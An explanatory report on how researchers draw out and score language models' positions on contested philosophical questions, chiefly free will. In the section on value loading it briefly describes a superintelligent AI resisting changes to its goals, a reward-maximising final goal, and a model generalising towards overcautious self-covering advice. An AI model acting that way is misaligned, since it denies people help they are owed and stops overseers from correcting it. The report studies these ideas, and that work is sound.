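# The positions language models take on philosophical dilemmas, and whether they show values loaded by training

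## What it means to ask a chatbot for a philosophical position

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude questions that philosophers have argued over for centuries, including whether people have free will. The reply usually takes one of three forms. The chatbot may describe several views and leave the choice to the user. These views are compatibilism (free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every event), libertarianism (people have free will, and this requires determinism to be false) and the view that nobody has free will. It may refuse to answer, often on the ground that a program has no opinions. Or it may take a position, for example that people do have free will in the sense that matters for praise and blame.

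Surveys of views, refusals and positions are not always easy to tell apart. A survey can close with a sentence that favours one view, and a model that refuses to take a side can take one when the user allows only "yes" or "no". This report therefore uses *position* narrowly, to mean the answer a model gives to a contested question under a stated prompt. The term does not imply that the model believes the answer, which is a separate dispute.

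The form of answer a user gets depends partly on the developer's policy. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants its models to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda. An even-handed survey of views may therefore be as much a product of training as a flat "yes", so it does not prove that the model has no leaning.

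### How a chatbot comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

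After "To be or not to", the model might give its highest probability to "be". To write something longer, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the result.

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's weights to make it better at predicting text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given "Do people have free will?", a base model might continue with an essay or with more exam questions, since either could follow that sentence on a web page. In post-training, developers first teach the base model to hold a conversation by training it on chosen examples of prompts and responses. They then use human rankings of its responses to train it towards helpful,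 honest and harmless ones. A leaning on free will could enter at either stage, because the pretraining text may defend some views more often than others, and the people who rank responses may prefer one kind of reply.

A chatbot's answer also depends on how the model is deployed. A business that builds a product on the model (an "operator") can write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows operators to give Claude a different name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp". They may also have it decline certain questions, or switch off its balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example in a service that offers debate practice. Two people who ask the same model about free will on two websites can therefore get opposite replies, even though neither operator has changed the model's weights.

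A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because its software commonly picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Two answers will then match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), not much more often than two coin tosses would, and the chance of ten "yes" answers in a row is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). If a second model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, two of its answers will match about 90% of the time. Both models will usually answer "yes", so a single answer is not enough to tell them apart.

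The first tokens sampled in a long reply matter most, because every later token depends on them. A reply that happens to begin with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons for "yes". If a researcher sets the software to always take the most probable token, a model with a 51 to 49 split in favour of "yes" will answer "yes" on every run. Identical answers under that setting therefore reveal almost nothing about how strongly the model favours an answer.

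The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not show that it cannot favour a philosophical view. Inferring that it cannot is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimises the model for things other than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. Researchers have to test the finished model to find out whether it leans towards compatibilism.

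### Professional philosophers as the baseline

Whether a pattern of answers looks lopsided or ordinary depends on what it is compared with. The usual comparison is the PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of professional philosophers that ran in 2009 and again in October and November 2020. For the 2020 survey, the organisers listed 7,685 people in departments that grant bachelor's degrees. Of these, 6,112 were regular faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the other 1,573 worked elsewhere and published in English. Of those listed, 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey.

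The organisers wrote 100 questions. Everyone got the same 40, and each of the other 60, which were often more specialised, went to a random sixth of the respondents. Respondents could also answer further questions if they wished. Each question gives a topic and a few options; for free will, the options are compatibilism, libertarianism and no free will. Respondents could "accept" an option or "lean toward" it, judge several options separately, write in an alternative, or say they were not familiar enough with the issue. The headline percentages combine respondents who accept a view with those who lean toward it, and leave out those who skipped the question or did not know the topic.

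The comparison with a chatbot is looser than it looks, for two reasons. A philosopher who thought the options were badly drawn could say so and be counted under "other", whereas an experimenter may give a model only the listed options. The percentages also measure different things, since 60% of philosophers is a share of separate people and 60% of a model's runs is a share of repeated draws from one system.

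A majority among philosophers doesn't make an answer correct either. The organisers say it is unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth, and they do not offer their results as a guide to it. Among comparable departments, more respondents viewed aesthetic value as objective in 2009, but more viewed it as subjective in 2020, though aesthetic value itself presumably had not changed. The survey also drew on a particular group of philosophers, with 1,430 respondents placing themselves in the analytic tradition and 1,004 working in the United States. The organisers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that were familiar enough to respondents and fitted the multiple-choice format.

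A chatbot that endorses compatibilism, as most of the philosophers did, shares the majority view of one profession, possibly because it learned from that profession's writings. Disagreeing with the majority would not by itself be a mistake.

### Two senses of "value loading"

The phrase comes from a debate about machines much more capable than any chatbot of its time. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asks how designers could "get some value into an artificial agent" so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. He names this the value-loading problem. Designers cannot list every situation such an agent might meet and write down the right action for each, so they need a general rule. One candidate is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible world w. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

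EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) × U(w)

Now suppose a programmer wants U to measure happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it in terms of enjoyment or human nature leaves those terms to be defined too. The programmer must eventually express the definition in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom compares the task to vision, which seems simple to people only because their brains do the work unconsciously. He judges that writing out any plausible human value in code is "hopelessly out of reach" for a superintelligent system acting on its own.

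Timing is also a problem, because a machine that is still unintelligent may be unable to represent a human value, while a superintelligent one may resist having its goals changed. Bostrom considers several indirect ways of giving a machine human values, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He objects that the system gets better at estimating what brings reward, but its final goal is still to maximise reward.

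The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought this too pessimistic. In a reply that the reading-group post *Superintelligence 20* reproduces, he argues that understanding ethics as ordinary people do is one of the easier problems in AI, and that it is hard to see what would then stop engineers from getting a machine to follow the morality it understands. Language models support much of his first point. They use the word "happiness" competently because they learned from text in which people use it, although nobody wrote them a definition. But his second point does not follow from the first. A model's ability to explain Kant's and Mill's theories equally well doesn't establish which of them, if either, guides its advice.

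Later writers have sometimes defined value loading to include only good values. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes it as building superintelligences that want outcomes beneficial for intelligent life over the long run. Bostrom's wording does not specify which value is loaded. This makes it more useful for discussing chatbots, since a developer could succeed in loading a value that many of its users reject.

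Developers now attempt this deliberately. Askell and Carlsmith write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They also warn that the behaviour may not always match the document, and that training may leave a model with flawed, unintended values. In one of their examples, if developers teach Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person, Claude might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

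OpenAI, by contrast, treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its written rules for the models. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of those rules and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This restraint also rests on values, which OpenAI names as human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Askell and Carlsmith similarly concede that their intentions for Claude's ethics are not fully neutral across philosophical positions.

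The other sense of value loading is the descriptive claim that training *has* left models with systematic evaluative leanings. This sense requires less than Bostrom's problem does, because a leaning need not be a final goal; a stable tendency in what a model asserts and recommends is enough. Training may also produce leanings that developers did not intend, or fail to produce ones they did. Consistent answers about free will or trolley problems may be evidence for the descriptive claim, but the strength of that evidence depends first on the kind of question.

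### Why the question has to be open

A model's consistent answer needs an explanation other than accuracy only when evidence and argument leave room for more than one answer. Any competent model will say that 17 is prime however the user phrases the question, but that doesn't show a value, because a proof settles the matter. Askell and Carlsmith treat metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true) and normative ethics (the study of which acts are right) as unresolved. If a Claude model said in every conversation that moral realism is true, it would be claiming more than its developers claim to know.

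A philosophical question must be open for a model's answer to show its values, but openness is not enough. Free will is an awkward case because the question is partly about physics (do earlier causes determine every event?), partly conceptual (what does "free" require?) and partly moral (who deserves blame?). A model could favour compatibilism because the published arguments for it are better or more numerous, which would be closer to a theoretical judgement than to a value. The trolley problem asks what a person ought to do when they can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, so a steady answer to it bears more directly on values.

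People hardly disagree about some moral questions. A model that condemns torture for amusement makes a value judgment, but the judgment reveals little about any particular leaning, because almost everyone whose writing the model was trained on would agree.

### Five conditions

Suppose a model answers an open question and its answer favours one side. Five conditions must be met before we can conclude that the answer shows value loading in the descriptive sense. These conditions are a working guide rather than an established test, and each is a matter of degree.

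- Repeatability: the model gives the same answer when someone asks the identical question again, with sampling switched on. A model that says "yes" seven times in ten has a tilt, though a modest one.

- Robustness: the answer survives changes that ought not to matter, such as a synonym, a new order of options, another language or an irrelevant detail. Millière and Buckner make the parallel point about ability. Good performance on a test is only defeasible evidence of competence, and when success collapses after a trivial variation, the model may have relied on superficial patterns in the text. Likewise, if a model picks compatibilism as option A and drops it as option C, the experiment has probably measured a preference for the letter A.

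- Coherence: answers to related questions fit together. A model that endorses compatibilism and then writes, two questions later, that determinism would rule out free action has contradicted itself. It may have a stable response to one sentence without having a stable view of the subject.

- Origin in training: the leaning is there without a system prompt that asks for it, and it persists under a variety of unrelated prompts. Leaving the system prompt empty does not quite remove the context. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a missing system prompt as a sign that it is probably dealing with a developer or a tester, so an experimenter who sends bare questions may see different behaviour from the one that an ordinary user sees.

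- Carry-over: the leaning appears in advice and action, where nobody has asked for a philosophical opinion. Take a model that denies free will whenever the question comes up by name. A user then asks how to treat a friend who broke a promise, and the model writes at length about what the friend deserves. Its denial of free will may be no more than a habit of answering one type of question.

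## How a position is drawn out of a model and scored

Before researchers can report that a model favours compatibilism, they have to choose a question, write a prompt around it, run the prompt one or more times, sort the replies into categories, turn the counts into a score and compare the score with a baseline. This procedure is called *elicitation*, and any step in it can create an apparent leaning or hide a real one.

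### Choosing the question

Researchers can borrow questions from a survey of people or write new ones. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, borrowed 206 from the World Values Survey, which more than 129,000 people had answered, so they could compare the models' answers with people's. But some survey questions make little sense for a language model, such as the one about how important family is in the respondent's life.

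Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote dilemmas instead for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, partly because questionnaires about traits and opinions assume a respondent with agency. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as a terminally ill mother who asks her child to help her die, and 687 easy ones, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian. The easy scenarios are a control. If a model can't reliably choose to slow down, it is probably failing to follow the instructions, and its answers to the ambiguous scenarios mean little. The 28 models surveyed are now long out of date, but the method is still a clear example.

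The researchers relied on their own judgement that the hard scenarios were ambiguous, whereas three paid annotators checked that each easy scenario had a clearly better option. GPT-4 drafted the easy scenarios and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, drafted most of the hard ones. Both models then answered the survey they had helped write. The wording of an option can also affect which one a model chooses: the same act can be described as "I assist in suicide" or "I help my mother die, as she asked".

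As a precaution, researchers can vary one feature of a scenario and hold the rest fixed. They can then attribute a difference in scores to that feature with more confidence than if the scenarios were unrelated. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to generate 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The scenarios differ in which right is restricted, how severely, and what kind of emergency there is, if any.

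### Writing the prompt

The same question can go to a model in several formats.

- A direct question, such as "Do people have free will?", is closest to what users type. It also gives the model most room to survey the views or decline.
- A hypothetical question, such as "If you had opinions, would you say that people have free will?", may get past the usual disclaimer that a program has no opinions. The risk is that the model treats it as a request to imagine a speaker, and then the answer belongs to the imagined speaker.
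- In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". A model with no preference still has to print a letter, so something irrelevant, such as which option comes first, may decide the matter.
- On an agreement scale, the model gives a number. Samway and colleagues used 1 for strong rejection of the government's action and 5 for strong endorsement. A 3 is hard to interpret, because it can express a balanced judgement or a polite refusal.
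- With open text, the model answers in its own words and somebody has to classify the answer afterwards.

The answer format can change the result. Samway and colleagues compared eleven models with four human annotators on a subset of 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from the humans on the numerical scale, but nine of the eleven did in open text, most of them by endorsing restrictions more often. The human baseline is small.

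An example of the answer format can bias a model toward the answer shown in it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested a template whose dummy question ended with "Answer: C". Judged by its token probabilities, Llama2-70b-Chat chose C about 85% of the time with this template, compared with 32% when it was only told to start its answer with a letter.

MoralChoice deals with this by putting each question in six forms. The researchers wrote three templates, in which the model has to pick A or B, repeat the preferred option word for word, or say yes or no to "Do you prefer this action over that one?" They ran each template with the two actions in both orders. They weighted the six forms equally, but point out that nobody knows how often real users would phrase a question in each way, and that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

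### The model's own answer and a predicted answer

A small change in a prompt can turn a request for the model's answer into a request for a prediction. If the prompt changes from "Do people have free will?" to "What would a retired priest say about free will?", the model can predict a view that it would reject when asked directly.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict people's survey answers. The models received descriptions of real survey respondents in the United States and Germany, with a system prompt that began "You are a political scientist predicting responses". The researchers generated 32 million simulated responses by eight methods and checked them against what the respondents had said. Models did best when the software restricted them to the listed options. There is no such record against which to check a model's own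 position on free will, so this result doesn't establish that restriction is the best way to elicit it. Ahnert and colleagues distinguish their aim from evaluating the model.

"What do most philosophers think?" clearly calls for a prediction, but "You are a philosopher. Do people have free will?" might get either the model's usual answer or its idea of a typical philosopher's answer. A study that uses prompts like the second measures a persona, at least in part.

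### Sampling the replies

A setting called temperature affects how much a model's replies vary from one run to the next. At temperature T, the software replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one makes the most probable token even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks it.

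Taking only a few samples at a low temperature hides minority answers. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an option has a probability of 10%, and five samples at temperature 0.7 will miss it 81% of the time. At temperature 1, they would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The difference arises because, with two options, the lower temperature reduces the 10% option's probability to about 4% on each draw.

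The standard error of an estimated share is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of independent samples. For a true share of 70%, it is about 14 percentage points with ten samples and under 5 with a hundred. Scherrer and colleagues took ten samples of each form of a hard question at temperature 1, for a total of 60 replies per scenario.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran each comparison in *Incoherent Values?* twenty times at temperature 0, ten times with the options in each order. This gives little more information than running it once in each order.

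Each question should also start a new conversation, as in MoralChoice, because otherwise the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. Scherrer and colleagues recorded the date of each query, since a company can change a model that others can use only through its servers.

### Reading the choice from text or from probabilities

The obvious way to find out what a model chose is to let it write and then read the text. The alternative is to look at the probabilities before it writes anything. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the raw score (or logit) l that the network assigns to each option letter as the next token, and converts the scores into shares:

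p(A) = exp(l_A) / Σ_k exp(l_k)

where k runs over the listed letters only. A single run gives the whole distribution, including options that sampling might miss. Researchers took up this method when it suited the models they had. As *Look at the Text* (2024) recounts, models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written continuations were hard to interpret, so it made sense to rank the listed options by probability.

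A modern chatbot may not begin its answer with a letter. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 2% to "A", 1% to "B", and the remaining 97% to tokens that begin sentences such as "As an AI…" or "Philosophers disagree…". The formula excludes the 97%, so the result is a two-to-one preference for A.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the two readings disagree. They asked six models 414 opinion-poll questions, shuffled the options ten times, and compared the most probable letter with the option that the written answer supported. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed in up to 66% of cases. Refusals explained many of the mismatches, but not all. The largest model in the same family had a mismatch rate as low as 13%. Because the rate varied this much and all six models are now old, the size of the gap may not carry over to current chatbots, but its causes (opening phrases and refusals) do.

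One repair researchers have tried is to write the start of the model's reply, for example "Certainly! I would select option", and read the next token. This makes an option letter much more likely, but it also supplies the model's agreement to answer and makes refusal harder. Another is to score the complete text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its perplexity, which is lower the more probable the model finds the text. The share of option k is then (1/ppl_k) / Σ_j (1/ppl_j). In tests by Shen and colleagues, this reading changed least when they altered the prompt style or the option labels, though all three readings changed considerably. Stability is not enough, however, since, as they observe, a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

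Token probabilities are even less suitable for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) points out that the reasoning determines the final output, so probabilities taken straight after the question may not match the model's final answers. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities after the reasoning instead. This is better, but each reading then depends on one chain, and another run might lead to a different answer. Many companies also don't release the full probabilities.

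A third option is to have the model state a percentage for every answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses this method in a study of travel destinations because the other two were infeasible at its scale. For philosophical positions, I would treat it as a separate measurement, because the stated percentages are themselves generated text. A model could write "compatibilism: 60%" and still choose compatibilism in 95 runs out of 100.

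When the written answer and the token probabilities disagree, it makes more sense to treat the written answer as the model's position, because that is what a user would receive.

### Coding the replies, including refusals

The next step is to sort the replies into categories. A program can sort short replies by looking for "A" or "yes", but this often fails on longer ones. In Wang and colleagues' data, simple string matching classified only 55% of replies correctly, while a small model they trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies classified 99% correctly.

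Refusals are harder to score because researchers have to decide how to count them. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 40 favor compatibilism, 10 favor libertarianism and 50 are refusals. Support for compatibilism is 40% if refusals are included in the total and 80% if they are excluded.

| Treatment of refusals | Compatibilism | Libertarianism | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 20% | – |
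| Split them equally between the two options | 65% | 35% | – |
| Count them as a category | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Studies differ in how they treat invalid answers and refusals. Scherrer and colleagues dropped invalid answers and entered 0.5 for any form of a question to which a model gave no valid answer. Shen and colleagues split invalid answers equally. Wang and colleagues counted refusals as an answer. Counting refusals as an answer loses the least information, and a reader can work out the other two treatments from it. Entering 0.5 is the most misleading, because a model that always refuses then looks the same as one that splits its answers evenly.

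Researchers can also use the prompt to suppress refusals. In MoralChoice, the system prompt included a rule that an answer was "not allowed to start with" phrases such as "I cannot". This produced more usable answers, but some models still refused, and the prompt differed from what a user would send.

Some replies are not refusals but still fit none of the scoring categories. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked models for free-text advice on everyday dilemmas and tried to match each reply to one of four prepared courses of action. Between 0.5% and 1.5% of replies matched none. In a sample of 100 such replies, 62 sent the person to the police, the courts or another formal channel, and the other 38 offered moral generalities without a usable plan. Advice to call the police is surely a kind of answer, but it went uncounted because none of the four options covered it.

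### Using a second model as the coder

Paying people to read thousands of long replies is expensive, so researchers often use another language model, known as a judge. The judge receives the question, the reply and the categories, and returns a label.

The judge may have leanings of its own. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to label more than half of the replies, and then switched to GPT-4.1. To check it, they had two people label 100 replies on the same five-point scale. The two people gave exactly the same label 56% of the time and came within one point of each other 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.43:

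κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Only four of the labels from GPT-4.1, the judge, differed by two or more points from either person's, so it rarely confused endorsement with rejection. But a difference of half a point between two models could easily come from where a coder draws the line between "neutral" and "conditionally endorse", which people also disagree about.

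Hao and colleagues tried five judges on 500 cases and rejected three. Two of these overlooked points in the replies, and the third, GPT-5.1, credited replies with points they didn't contain. The remaining two, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, ranked the tested models alike, and their scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with human scores. GLM-4.6 was also one of the tested models, but it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers, since Qwen3-Max scored them slightly higher than GLM-4.6 did.

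A judge's bias is harder to detect when the model it grades shares that bias. If both default to compatibilism, the judge may code a reply as neutral when it covers the positions evenly but ends by slightly favoring compatibilism. Only human coders who don't know which model wrote the reply are likely to catch this.

### From counts to measures

MoralChoice provides the basic formula. For a question in form z, with M sampled replies, the estimated probability of option a is its share of the replies:

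p(a | z) = (number of replies coded as a) / M

The overall figure is the average over all the forms in the set Z, which contains the different wordings and orders:

p(a) = (1/|Z|) × Σ_z p(a | z)

Shannon entropy then expresses how divided the answers are:

H = −Σ_a p(a) × log₂ p(a)

With two options, the entropy H is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits its answers evenly. An 80/20 split gives about 0.7 bits, which Scherrer and colleagues used as their threshold for calling a model certain. Entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, so a model that chooses compatibilism 80% of the time has the same entropy as one that rejects it 80% of the time.

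In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 200 times to choose between options A and B. The model chooses A in 90 of 100 replies when A comes first and in 50 of 100 when A comes second.

- The average share for A is (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%.
- The effect of order is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points.
- The entropy of the averaged answers is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits.

The order effect is far too large to be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. The researcher may conclude that the model leans towards A under this wording, and also towards whichever option comes first. These two leanings are equally strong in terms of odds. The model chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first, but only half the time when A comes second, because the leanings then cancel out. A study that always put A first would have reported 90% and missed the order effect.

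The average alone would not reveal the effect of order either, because a second model that chose A 70% of the time in both orders would have the same average and the same entropy of 0.88 bits. To separate the two cases, Scherrer and colleagues compare the entropy of the average with the average of the entropies. For the first model, the entropies in the two orders are 0.47 and 1 bit, which average 0.73, so about 0.15 of the 0.88 bits comes from the order, compared with none for the second model. The researcher can't conclude anything from either result about wordings they haven't tried.

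### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

With many options, researchers often present two at a time and work out a ranking from the results. A random-utility model assigns each option a score, or utility, with some noise. In the Thurstone version that Mazeika and colleagues used, the utility of option x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

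P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The Bradley–Terry version is simpler and gives each option a single number u:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

If the Bradley–Terry scores are 1 for compatibilism, 0 for libertarianism and −1 for no free will, the formula predicts that the model will choose compatibilism over libertarianism 73% of the time and over no free will 88% of the time. In practice, the researcher starts with the observed choices and uses a computer to search for the scores that best reproduce them.

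The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of scenarios. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and running each pair ten times took 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, so they queried only the pairs likely to be most informative. They also swapped the order of each pair and pooled the counts. Pooling cancels a simple preference for the first option, but a pooled result of 50% can mean either that the model has no preference between the outcomes and always prints "A", or that it answers at random.

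Mazeika and colleagues treat a good fit as evidence that the preferences are coherent. Ajayi and colleagues object, following an argument in philosophy, that a utility function can always be fitted to a set of choices. Taken literally, this is too strong. If a model chose compatibilism over libertarianism, libertarianism over no free will, and no free will over compatibilism, each 70% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry scores would be equal and would predict 50% for every pair, a visibly bad fit. But Ajayi and colleagues are right that a ranking that fits one list of options may fail on new ones, so researchers have to test it on those too.

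### Comparing with a baseline

A share of 70% is easier to interpret next to another number. The simplest is chance, which is 50% with two options and 33% with three. For human baselines, Shen and colleagues use a score that runs from 0 to 1:

alignment = 1 − EMD / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest total movement of probability that would turn the model's distribution into the human one, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Suppose half the people in a survey answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, while a model always answers 3. The averages are identical, but the distance is 2, so the alignment is only 0.5.

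This measure requires options with a natural order, which the free-will options in the survey of professional philosophers don't have. The total variation distance is a better choice there because it treats every pair of options as equally far apart. It is ½ × Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|, where p(a) and q(a) are the model's and the philosophers' shares for option a.

### From choices to value rankings

To identify which values a model's choices in dilemmas express, researchers label each option with a value and count how often the model chooses options with each label.

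*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two possible courses of action. GPT-4o named the core value behind each option in one to four words. In one dilemma, it chose "Fulfillment" for moving to a city and "Stability" for staying in a small town. The researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 different values by meaning in three rounds, with GPT-4o naming the groups, until four groups remained: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection.

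Three models then chose an option in each dilemma. For two values i and j, the winning rate is

R_ij = (times the model chose the option with value i) / (dilemmas that set i against j)

and a value's overall score is the average of its three winning rates against the others. A score above 0.5 means that the value wins more often than it loses. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

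The ranking this procedure yields depends heavily on the labels. Suppose someone is considering staying in a small town near their ageing parents. GPT-4o could reasonably label staying as stability or as family care. If the tested model recommends leaving, that same advice counts as a loss for Security & Stability under the first label and for Benevolence & Connection under the second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one option may express several values and that allowing only one is a simplification.

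Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of the labels, and both accepted 92%. They judged whether each label and GPT-4o's justification for it were appropriate, which is an easier test to pass than one in which people label the options without seeing GPT-4o's answer. GPT-4o also saw a list of each option's drawbacks and benefits when it assigned the labels, whereas the models that made the choices saw only the dilemma and the two options. A label may therefore rest on a consideration that was less prominent when the model chose.

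The neutral mark of 0.5 is also questionable. If people who post on career forums tend to describe jobs they should leave, a sensible adviser would often recommend leaving, and so would choose "growth" over "stability" even without a general preference for growth. Human choices on the same dilemmas would help show whether a model's score reflects such a preference or the mix of dilemmas.

To build the D2VBench benchmark, Hao and colleagues drew up 158 value concepts, such as environmental safety, then used language models and human annotators to create 10,000 dilemmas in Chinese around them. In one, a pesticide dealer wants to stop selling toxic products but faces opposition from family, farmers and competitors. Each dilemma has four possible courses of action, and each action has about 13 considerations that a good justification might mention. The tested model answers in its own words. Two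 judges then match the answer to one or more of the four actions and count how many of the considerations it covers.

For each matched action, the score is the percentage of its considerations that the answer covers. The final score is a weighted average over the matched actions, with a weight of 1.5 for the action that annotators thought closest to "universal values" and 1 for the others. Suppose an answer matches two actions, covering 9 of 13 considerations (69%) for the one with the higher weight and 5 of 13 (38%) for the other. Its final score is (1.5 × 69 + 38) / 2.5, or about 57.

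When an answer matches only one action, the weight cancels out, so an answer that covers 9 of 13 considerations scores 69 whether or not the annotators favoured the action it recommends. The tested models are also prompted to discuss the same five kinds of consideration that the judges score, such as risk and feasibility. A high score on D2VBench therefore mostly indicates a thorough justification, and it can't be used to rank a model's values as winning rates can.

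## What models say about free will and determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens next. It threatens free will through a short argument:

1. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything that anyone does.
2. Nobody can change the distant past or the laws of nature.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody could have done anything other than what they did.
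4. People act freely only if they could have done otherwise.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely.

Libertarians (in the philosophical, not political, sense) accept this reasoning but hold that people act freely, so they conclude that determinism is false. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gives the example of Robert Kane, who argues that quantum indeterminacy leaves room for free choices. People who deny free will, such as Robert Sapolsky, also accept the reasoning. Many of them add that indeterminism would not help, because a random event in the brain gives a person no more control than a determined one.

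Compatibilists have to reject a step. Daniel Dennett sometimes rejected step 4. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly told the Church "Here I stand; I can do no other". People still regard Luther's stand as free. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps step 4 and disputes step 3. List argues that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was unwilling to give up. On this view, we use "could" when we describe people as agents with options, and a person can have options in that sense even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

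Much of the dispute between compatibilists and sceptics is about what "free will" has to mean. List points out that a judge treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature. A sceptic can accept that difference and still deny that the criminal ultimately deserves blame.

### Polls that offer all three views

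The PhilPapers Survey asked, "Free will: libertarianism, no free will, or compatibilism?" PhilPeople's results page, *Free will*, reports answers from 1,758 philosophers in 2020. A small web project later put the same question to 39 language models.

| Answer | 39 models | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 69% | 59% |
| Libertarianism | 0% | 19% |
| No free will | 26% | 11% |
| Anything else | 5% | 11% |

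For the philosophers, "anything else" includes the 4.6% who were undecided and the 2.5% who found the question too unclear to answer.

The compatibilist majority is the least surprising result in the table. With only 39 models, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the models' 10-point lead over the philosophers could easily be chance. The lack of libertarians is more striking, because the chance of finding none among 39 randomly chosen philosophers would be about 3 in 10,000. The chance that ten or more of those philosophers would deny free will, as 26% of the models do, would be about 1 in 100.

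Those odds overstate the evidence because models are less independent than randomly chosen philosophers. Companies release several versions of one model and train on much of the same text. If the 39 models were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of finding no libertarians would be about 12%. Each percentage is a share of models, so it does not show how often any one model would repeat its answer.

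An earlier, smaller poll had a similar result. In January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 how they would answer the survey "if you had opinions". All five chose compatibilism, for similar reasons. GPT-4o wrote that free will can coexist with determinism if freedom means acting on one's desires and intentions without external compulsion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited the capacity for rational deliberation. These models are now old, and the hypothetical wording may have led them to give an imagined speaker's view. David Freeborn's own comparison, described in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, found that models often agree on other survey questions that divide philosophers, but he is cautious about calling their answers beliefs.

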